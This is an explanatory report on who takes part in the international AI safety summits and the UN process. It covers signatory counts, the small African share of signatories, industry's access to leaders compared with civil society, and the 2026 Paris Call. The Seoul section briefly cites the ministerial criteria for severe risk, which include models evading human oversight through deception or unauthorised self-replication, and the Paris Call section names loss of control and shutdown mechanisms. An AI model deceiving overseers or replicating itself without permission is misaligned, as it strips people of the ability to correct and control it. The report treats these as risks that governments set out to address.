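# Who takes part in AI safety summits: smaller nations, non-industry voices and the United Nations

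## What are the AI safety summits, and what is the UN doing alongside them?

The AI safety summits are a series of international meetings where governments, AI companies and invited experts discuss how to manage advanced artificial intelligence. A different government volunteers to host each one. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and meetings in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Switzerland will host the next in Geneva in June 2027. The series is not based on a treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) called it an "improvised sequence" that had nonetheless kept a regular rhythm. The United Nations runs a separate process, created by its member states in August 2025 and open to all of them.

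### Why governments began to meet

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), traces the first summit to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence letter that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. They also met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that month and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced a summit within weeks. A House of Lords committee had proposed something similar in 2018, with an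 emphasis on ethics, but nothing had come of it.

The meeting was to deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can build. Shortly before the summit, Sunak complained that only the people making these models were testing them, and that even they did not fully understand the technology. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, lists the host's two main concerns as misuse, for example by someone who uses a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, meaning harm from advanced systems that do not follow human values and intentions. The summit would mostly leave aside misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, which officials considered matters for national governments and for international bodies already working on them.

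### From safety to action to impact

Delegations met at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The organisers had found it hard to decide whether to invite China. Some Conservative politicians objected, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China sent a delegation, which endorsed the agreement.

That result was the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they were particularly worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to address them, which could differ between countries. They encouraged companies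 to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They also resolved to cooperate with more countries, so wider participation was an official aim from the start. The summit led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the participants agreed to meet again.

South Korea and the UK co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Safety was now one of three official goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. The governments produced three texts, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, in which they described the three goals as interrelated. They annexed a Statement of Intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, aiming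 to build a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

A day later ministers from a larger group of countries agreed a Ministerial Statement, which contains the most specific passage on danger in any of the main government texts from the four summits. The ministers counted a model as a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight through deception or by replicating itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready by the next summit.

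The UK government announced that 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, had made safety commitments at the Seoul summit. They agreed to be publicly transparent about how they approach frontier safety, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the official page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

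France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The main text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, published with a list of signatories by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The signatories' priorities included narrower digital divides, less market concentration, a better understanding of AI's effects on jobs, and environmentally sustainable AI. They launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest and noted that a summit had discussed AI's energy use for the first time. They addressed frontier risk only briefly, commending the safety work of Bletchley and Seoul, noting the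 voluntary commitments made there, and writing that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety".

The fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026 and was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. The Indian organisers arranged it around three "Sutras", or guiding principles (people, planet and progress), and seven "Chakras", or areas of work. The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), follows the same seven areas. Much of it concerns access to affordable connectivity and computing, open-source applications, and training for workers and public officials. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", the endorsing governments, including the United States, the UK and China, recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not use the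 words "frontier" or "safety".

Companies again made separate commitments in New Delhi. According to the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, the companies pledged to advance understanding of how people use AI in practice and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures.

*India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, presents the movement from safety to action to impact as a step from aspirational declarations towards implementation. The subject of the summit texts also changed, from mainly the dangers of a few very capable models at Bletchley to mainly spreading the benefits of AI in general at New Delhi. The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva in 2027, as the broadcaster La Télé reported in *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

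All of these summit texts are voluntary, so signing one places no legal duty on a government, and no court or agency can enforce it. At Bletchley the governments "affirm" and "resolve", often "as appropriate". The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) labels the Paris statement "NBI", EU shorthand for a non-binding instrument. The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The company commitments are also voluntary, and IDSA points out that a firm faces no penalty for ignoring its Seoul promises. Even so, Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with strengthening the safety teams inside AI companies, and they count the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the later initiatives that built on summit commitments.

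### The UN track

The UN's process began with the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, adopted in September 2024. Member states decided in the compact to create a scientific panel on AI and start a dialogue on how to govern it. They settled the details on 26 August 2025 in the UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts, who are to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments and others with a stake in AI governance. Both cover only non-military matters. The General Assembly approved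 the panel's members on 12 February 2026, four days before the New Delhi summit opened, and the Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July. The summits and the UN process are linked. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to both UN bodies, and a Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, used the first Global Dialogue to announce the dates of the 2027 summit, 21 and 22 June, as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

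### Terms for who takes part

In a *multilateral* process, governments decide matters among themselves. A *multistakeholder* process also includes companies, academics, technical experts and civil society. *Civil society* means organised groups outside government and business, such as human rights or consumer organisations. *Non-industry voices* are civil society, trade unions, academics and the communities that AI affects, who represent neither a government nor an AI company.

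A single event can be both multilateral and multistakeholder. Companies and civil society groups attend many of the summit sessions, but the declarations are agreements among governments and international organisations. Only member states voted to create the Global Dialogue, and they then opened its plenary meeting to other stakeholders. So when an official calls a process multistakeholder, other stakeholders may have access to only some parts of it.

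A *small-group approach* leaves rule-making to a limited set of states, chosen for their power, expertise or agreement with one another. Velasco and colleagues propose a partial version for the summits. A core track on advanced AI would include the leading AI companies and admit countries by criteria such as AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers or concentration of experts. A second track, on AI in the public interest, would include a broader set of countries.

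*Global South* is the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, though some writers prefer "Global Majority". The term overlaps only partly with *smaller nations*, meaning states with little AI industry and little diplomatic weight. India, which has hosted a summit, is in the Global South but is not a smaller nation in this sense, while Iceland is a smaller nation outside the Global South.

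### Being invited, speaking, drafting and signing

Counts of who "took part" in a summit can mix together four different things.

The host decides who is invited. For Bletchley, the UK government capped attendance at around 100 and chose "a small number of countries", along with academics, companies and civil society representatives who had already given the subject some thought. Everyone else could watch the keynote speeches online, ask officials questions on social media, or contribute through workshops that bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy ran beforehand.

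*Speaking* means having the floor in a session, and it matters which session. In Paris, researchers, artists, businesses and civil society groups joined a large forum on the first day, and the heads of state and government held their own session on the second. A charity could therefore have spoken at the summit without addressing any head of government.

*Drafting* happens earlier, as does *agenda-setting*, which means choosing the subjects and who will write the texts. The French government started its contact groups in the summer of 2024 and had a steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group on governance that Singh and Verdier co-chaired for India and France. The group brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society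 organisations, and met for seven months to look for points of consensus.

The final statement was also well advanced before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union recorded that all its delegations had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February. The next day officials circulated the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) as a text "to be adopted" in Paris, with a small change to the title. A delegation that first saw the statement on 10 February could sign or decline, but probably had little chance of changing it.

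*Signing* is the easiest of the four to count, and a state can do it without the other three. New Zealand is not listed among the countries represented at Bletchley, but it joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the meeting. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance set out the American position in a speech, but the United States did not sign the statement.

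## Which countries take part, and which are left out?

The number of states endorsing the main summit text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi. Africa's share of the signatures hardly changed, and about half of the UN's 193 member states have not signed any of the texts. These figures come from the official lists, which are more reliable than the totals in news reports. Many of those totals count international organisations along with states, or were published while countries were still joining.

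None of the four hosts seems to have published a list of the countries it invited, so a country missing from the records may have declined, been unable to attend, or not been invited.

| Summit | Countries attending | States endorsing the main text | African states among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | 28 and the EU (New Zealand added in October 2024) | 3 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 20 on the participants list | Leaders: 10 and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | Leaders: 0. Ministers: 3 |
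| Paris, February 2025 | Over 90, or over 100 | 57 | 7 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | From over 80 to 118 | 90 and the EU | 12 |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The British organisers capped attendance at Bletchley because the venue was small and they wanted a tightly focused meeting, as Matt Clifford, a leading figure in the planning, explained in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). On 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened, the UK government listed 27 other governments as confirmed attendees. The summit declaration lists 28 states and the EU. New Zealand appears only among the attendees and Chile only in the declaration, but the lists otherwise match. The African participants were Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the Latin American participants were Brazil and Chile. No Caribbean or Pacific island country took part.

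The Seoul summit was smaller still, with 20 governments on the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Rwanda was the only African country on the list. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU issued the leaders' declaration. According to the text published by the Australian government, 27 states backed the ministerial statement.

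China attended in Seoul but endorsed neither text. Eight countries joined the ministerial statement but do not appear on the participants list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Some of their ministers may have joined by video, or the list may be incomplete. The list includes one African country, while the signatories include three.

### Paris

The final Paris statement opens by mentioning participants from over 100 countries, but these include researchers, companies and charities as well as governments. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that Australia and over 90 other countries attended. The version of the statement that the Council of the European Union circulated beforehand had "XX countries" in place of a number.

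The usual figure of 58 signatories comes from a press release by the Élysée, the French president's office, dated 11 February 2025. The release numbers the states from 1 to 58 but lists Estonia twice, so the correct total is 57. This includes the Vatican, which is not a UN member. The next six entries are international bodies, including UNESCO and the Council of Europe, which probably explains why HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64. The remaining nine entries are mostly civil society and research organisations, along with the AI company Hugging Face.

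AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), published a day later, reported 61 countries, citing the Élysée. A few more states may have signed by then, a possibility the Élysée had left open, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). But the press release lists the European Commission as entry 61, so the higher figure could also be a miscount.

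The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The American government gave no immediate reason. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, cites a Times report that the US had wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement leaves out existential risk but covers the other two subjects. If the Times was right, the US could press for changes to the wording before the summit closed, and then refused a text that met only one of its conditions.

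A spokesperson for the British prime minister told Reuters that the UK would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. According to HRD, the British government also complained that the declaration offered too little on global governance.

Four other countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Their absence attracted much less attention. Other governments and the press want to know why when a large state withholds its signature, but a smaller state can stay off the list without anyone asking whether it objected to the text or had nobody available to deal with it.

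### New Delhi

Attendance figures vary more for the New Delhi summit than for any other. A spokesperson for the Indian foreign ministry said 100 countries took part, with 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial delegations, according to Asianet Newsable's *India AI Impact Summit a grand success, says MEA's Randhir Jaiswal*. Open's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Highlights Multilingual AI and Data Centre Push at Impact Summit* (2026) gives a figure of 118 countries, while Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, wrote of delegations from over 80. The event had about 300,000 participants, so the higher figures may include countries whose citizens came without an official delegation.

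The signatures are easier to trace, because countries kept joining and the Indian government updated its total:

- On 21 February 2026 it announced 88 endorsements. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported the IT minister's breakdown: 86 countries and two international organisations.
- By 24 February there were 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, as in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
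- The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries. These are 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

Reports of "88 countries" or "91 countries" therefore overstate the number of states by two.

China endorsed the declaration, although TIME reported that it was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. The US also endorsed it, in the same week that the White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration is not binding, so the rise from 57 to 90 signatures is weak evidence of deeper agreement. Nigeria and Türkiye are the only original 28 Bletchley states missing from the New Delhi list. South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay signed in Paris but not in New Delhi.

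Only 19 states have endorsed all four summit texts, which are the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration. That count includes New Zealand, which signed the Bletchley Declaration late. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries among the 19, and the US, the UK and China are not among them. Another 96 UN member states, including Barbados, where a special summit on AI safety met in November 2026, are not listed as endorsing any of the four.

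### Africa's place at the summits

African states made up 11 per cent of the signatories at Bletchley and 13 per cent at New Delhi, compared with 28 per cent of the UN's members. More African countries signed each time the list grew, but their number rose only about as fast as that of other signatories.

The Indian government presented the New Delhi summit as one for the Global South, but Nalwoga (2026), writing for CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, found few Africans in the high-level sessions. The only African heads of state present were those of Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers came from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Nalwoga counted 11 African endorsements of the summit's declaration out of 92 countries attending, but 92 is the total number of entries on the official list of endorsements, which now includes 12 African countries. That still leaves 42 of Africa's 54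 UN members that did not endorse the declaration, including Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies.

Nalwoga suggests two explanations for the gap: poor consultation with Africans, or an agenda that did not match African priorities. The second seems less likely to account for most of it, because the declaration's main subjects, access and skills, are also central to the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. The declaration leaves out data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data about its own people, which Nalwoga names as a pillar of that strategy. But this omission would not explain why Togo sent a minister and still does not appear among the signatories.

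A few African governments have done more than sign summit texts. Rwanda helped prepare the New Delhi summit by co-chairing its working group on human capital. Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria were among the nine founding members of the platform for public interest AI launched in Paris. Other governments have only signed, such as Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which endorsed the New Delhi text after the summit had ended, too late to negotiate it.

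### The count of 7 and 118

The best-known figures on exclusion come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body set up by the UN Secretary-General. The experts checked which of the UN's 193 member states were party to each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none.

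The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024).

This selection capped the first number at seven, because the list included a G7 statement and the G7 has only seven member countries. The experts found two other countries that were party to six of the seven items. Neither belongs to the G7, so the item they lacked must be the G7 statement, and without it nine countries would have had a full score. The figure of seven is therefore evidence of little except that G7 members join most things.

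The count of 118 countries is more informative, but it also depends on what the experts left out. They excluded UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and the other on building countries' AI capacity. The Assembly adopted the first resolution by consensus, so if the experts had counted that as participation, no country would have scored zero. They also excluded regional initiatives, and did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the EU or the African Union.

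The 118 countries were outside seven processes that a limited group of countries ran, which does not mean they had no part in any international text on AI. They included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the UN's group of Western European and other states. Of the 75 countries with any involvement, 44 had joined only one or two of the seven initiatives.

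The count of six African states taking part in any of the initiatives is now out of date, as twelve have since endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The Global Dialogue in July 2026 was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

Full participation is also rare in a narrower comparison of 40 countries. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), produced by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, found that 6 of them had signed all five of the declarations it tracked. The index leaves out about 150 countries, so it provides little information about the smallest states.

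### The network of safety institutes

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes compare methods for testing advanced models, a technical role that countries do not get by signing a declaration. The network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent, and the US government convened its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, link the US role in setting up the network to cooperation on joint tests of frontier models.

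The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya was the only African member and the only founder that had not been part of the Seoul leaders' declaration. No Latin American country was a founding member, and neither was China or India. The membership was therefore much closer to the ten countries in the leaders' declaration than to the 27 in the ministerial statement. Most countries that had endorsed a summit declaration were left out of the group where officials worked out how to test the models.

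### Why small delegations stay away

The guest list was the main barrier at Bletchley, but money, staff and preparation probably mattered more at New Delhi, where the host wanted as many countries as possible. Nalwoga points to limited funds for attending global meetings consistently, unfinished national digital policies, and weak coordination between governments, companies and civil society. An official who spends a week at a summit is also away from a ministry that may have nobody else working on AI. Citizens of most African countries need a visa to enter Britain, France or Switzerland, which can add cost and delay. This is probably a smaller problem for ministers than for the advisers and independent experts a small delegation might want to bring.

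The number of meetings makes each of these problems worse. The Paris statement directed signatories to four more events in 2025: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference in China and the AI for Good summit. Zeng and colleagues describe further work on AI in the G7, the G20, the OECD, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and a separate series of summits on military AI. African governments also have regional meetings. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, records the Kigali summit in April 2025 and a high-level policy dialogue in Addis Ababa in May. A large foreign ministry can divide these forums among different teams, but a ministry with one or two digital specialists has to skip most of them.

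Technical expertise is harder to supply at short notice. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how weak university provision, scarce computing power and the emigration of researchers reduce the number of people who could advise a government. They also list 13 African countries that had a national AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. Six of those 13 later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, compared with six of the other 41 African countries. This is consistent with the idea that a government needs its own position before it can judge a text written by others. It does not prove that a strategy leads to participation, because countries with more money or more interest in AI may simply be more likely both to write a strategy and to endorse the declaration.

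Small size alone does not keep a country out, as the EU's smaller members show. Malta and Luxembourg received the Paris text through the Council of the European Union before the summit. The Council also circulated a revised draft of the New Delhi text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with the number of participating countries still blank. Their officials could read the drafts alongside 25 other governments and a shared secretariat. The African Union Commission signed the Paris statement but is not on the New Delhi list, and a common African position would have needed someone to coordinate it well before the summit. A government without such support can still send its ambassador for two days and endorse the result, but sparing an official for months of preparatory work, like that of the Paris group on governance, is much harder.

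## How much say do companies have compared with everyone else outside government?

AI companies have had better access to political leaders at the summits than unions, charities and universities have. It is much harder to establish whether the companies have also steered the official texts. Critics often combine both claims in the charge of *corporate capture*, which means that companies steer a public process towards their own interests.

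The number of staff a company sends to a summit doesn't show how much it influenced the declaration. A company can send hundreds of people without changing the text, or change a clause by talking to the right official months earlier, even if it sends nobody. Attendance, access to leaders, agenda-setting and influence on the text therefore need separate checks.

### The Bletchley guest list

Four weeks before the summit, UKTN reported that the British organisers planned a rough split of about 100 places between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. About 150 representatives came, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023).

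The official guest list named organisations, not people. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 "industry and related organisations" on it, half of them based in the United States. Thirty-four were technology companies, and the other six included trade bodies such as techUK.

The UK government list grouped academia and civil society under a separate heading. Some of these groups are sharp critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Others, such as the Alignment Research Center, work on catastrophic risk. But the heading also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of an AI company, so there were fewer independent groups than the length of the list suggests.

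Tech Monitor reported that Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, defended the selection of companies by saying that the summit should focus on those building the riskiest future models. Only a few firms could build such models in 2023, so this does not explain why most of the 34 companies were selected. Some of the others may have been useful because they supplied chips or cloud computing. One critic warned Tech Monitor that the event could become a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry".

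### The open letter and the speech from inside

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The British groups that coordinated the letter were the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the data campaign Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. FE News' *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* reproduces much of the text.

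The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected that the government was concentrating on remote existential risks from frontier systems while people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or getting unfair loan assessments because of their postcode. They argued that the corporations that had built the frontier systems were now trying to shape the rules.

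Amnesty International, Mozilla, several large British unions and union federations from other countries signed. The largest federation, the International Trade Union Confederation, has 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Kate Bell of the TUC said the organisers had denied unions and wider civil society proper representation.

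The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre summit engagement* says officials sought outside views beforehand because places at the summit were limited. A pre-summit workshop lets a union put its case to officials, but not to the ministers and chief executives who meet at the summit.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, signed the letter. Its executive director, Amba Kak, also attended both days of the summit and addressed government leaders and company executives on the second. Kak (2023) argued in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* that a handful of firms were gaining control over the economy because they held the data, computing power, skilled staff and capital. Kak said the race to build larger models would make this worse by raising demand for resources that few companies controlled. For example, Nvidia had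 a near monopoly on chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

Kak told the audience that there were "woefully few civil society voices in the room". Kak thought people who represented the public should drive the discussion, because the companies had a direct conflict of interest in its outcome. Sunak had just announced that companies had agreed to testing before they released new models. Kak welcomed the move towards independent testing but said the agreement would be fragile until legislators wrote it into law. Kak also asked whether the evaluators would have the access, money and legal protection they needed.

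The speech shows that critics of the industry were not entirely excluded, since one addressed heads of government and chief executives directly. It does support the claim that such critics were a small minority. Computer Weekly found a similar division after the summit. Government officials and industry representatives were positive about the event, while some others worried about how inclusive and useful it had been.

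### Seoul and Paris

At the Seoul summit, debate shifted from who was invited to what companies promised. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments there, under which each sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, with input from others such as its home government. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, civil society groups and technical experts welcomed the extra safety research but worried that narrow corporate interests dominated the field. They wanted mandatory commitments, wider participation by workers and the public, and tests of how AI systems affect people and institutions in real situations as well as how the models perform in a laboratory.

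The Paris summit was much larger, with over 1,000 participants. The French government presented it as AI's equivalent of the annual UN climate conferences, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. Civil society groups had places in the preparatory working groups and on a steering committee, but Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judged that civil society's impact varied and noted that access to the main summit was restricted.

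Many of the people Computer Weekly interviewed found the fringe events more valuable than the main conference. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said participants could speak more freely there about their anger at market concentration. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, hoped the Paris summit had set "the floor and not the ceiling" for civil society participation.

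Companies also gained a place in one of the main institutions from the summit. Google and Salesforce are "core partners" of Current AI, the foundation for public interest AI that President Emmanuel Macron launched there. Andrew Strait, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, expected its funders to pull it in different directions and thought much would depend on who sat on its governing board. A foundation of this kind needs money and technical help, so having company partners does not by itself show that companies control it. The partners' role would matter more if they could choose its projects.

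### New Delhi: open to the public, closed for a day

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 recorded participants at the New Delhi summit, twice the total of about 300,000 in other accounts. Either way, most of these people cannot have taken part in the official talks. The Indian government had opened the event to the general public, which no earlier host had done.

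The summit also did more than earlier ones to include outside groups. According to Hickok and colleagues, it set up working groups and expert engagement groups, accredited events held beforehand, and put civil society sessions on the main programme. Their side event drew over 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments.

The complaint about physical exclusion appears to concern one day, 19 February. Hickok and colleagues write that civil society could not attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Alanoca and Okolo report the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who said the organisers had shut civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the big technology companies' chief executives were there.

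Both accounts come from critics, but these critics took part in events at the summit, and they agree on the main fact. Neither account gives the organisers' reason. Security could explain why the organisers closed the day to the public, but not why they admitted company executives and could not find room for a few accredited charities or academics.

Nelson also objected that the summit overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. Getting a poor slot is a much milder problem than being excluded, but it also makes ministers less likely to hear the speakers.

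The comparison with a trade fair is partly literal, because the event included a large AI Expo. Hickok and colleagues apply it to the whole series, writing that the summits are often closer to "trade shows showcasing industrial prowess" than to governance forums. Nadesalingam's *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* describes dense rows of corporate stands in New Delhi and estimates that about 150 academics attended alongside "many hundreds" from industry. It gives no source for either number, so they are only a rough guide.

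The claim about access to leaders has firmer support. Modi joined discussions with the heads of Indian technology companies before the summit and later held a separate roundtable with chief executives. University representatives had no equivalent meeting, according to Nadesalingam. The best-known photograph from the summit shows Modi on stage hand in hand with the heads of mostly American AI companies. Hickok and colleagues point out that all of them were men.

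Companies also have a strong presence at AI events outside the summit series. Alanoca and Okolo say that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency runs in Geneva, came from technology companies. They also accuse the organisers of censoring critical speakers, including the researcher Abeba Birhane.

### The Paris Call

Companies and governments both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration, on 9 November 2026. Macron hosted the discussion at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, took part, many of them by video (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

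The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states among the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed with them: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The page also lists four civil society bodies. The declaration remained open to new endorsements.

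By the next day the list included nine states. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025. It omits Sakana AI and the civil society bodies without explanation. Its heading mentions only heads of state, heads of government and chief executives, so the civil society names may have been left out for editorial reasons.

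The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta are also missing, so several of the most important AI developers are outside the agreement.

| Subject | What the signatories promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with non-sensitive results in a standard format | When the framework will be ready, and who decides which results are sensitive |
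| Outside testers | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to restrict, pause or stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | What level of danger would oblige a company to use them |
| Incidents | Companies and governments will share information and build early warning systems | Whether they need a new body or mechanism for this |
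| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for people with concerns about systemic risks | How governments will stop employers from retaliating |

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French think tank that works to prevent major risks from AI, criticized the declaration for lacking enforcement power. CeSIA had made a similar complaint about New Delhi in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

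The wording of the Paris Call supports the objection. The signatories set no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk. The text is weaker in one important respect than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to hold back a model that was too risky. Under the Paris Call, developers must have a way to stop a model but make no promise about when they would stop it.

The toughest language is a commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The commitment adds little where those standards are already law, and nothing where no authority has established or recognised any. It could add something for a company in a country with voluntary standards, if the authority there checked compliance.

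On the other hand, the signatories returned to the dangers of frontier models, which the Paris and New Delhi summit texts barely covered. They named loss of control and model misalignment as risks that the common framework should address, much as the governments at Bletchley had done in 2023. Their shutdown promise covers unreleased models that a company uses internally. They also recognised that a company's internal governance must protect researchers who report concerns. Kak had asked in 2023 whether evaluators would have enough access and legal protection. The Paris Call partly addresses protection, but its provisions on access are heavily qualified.

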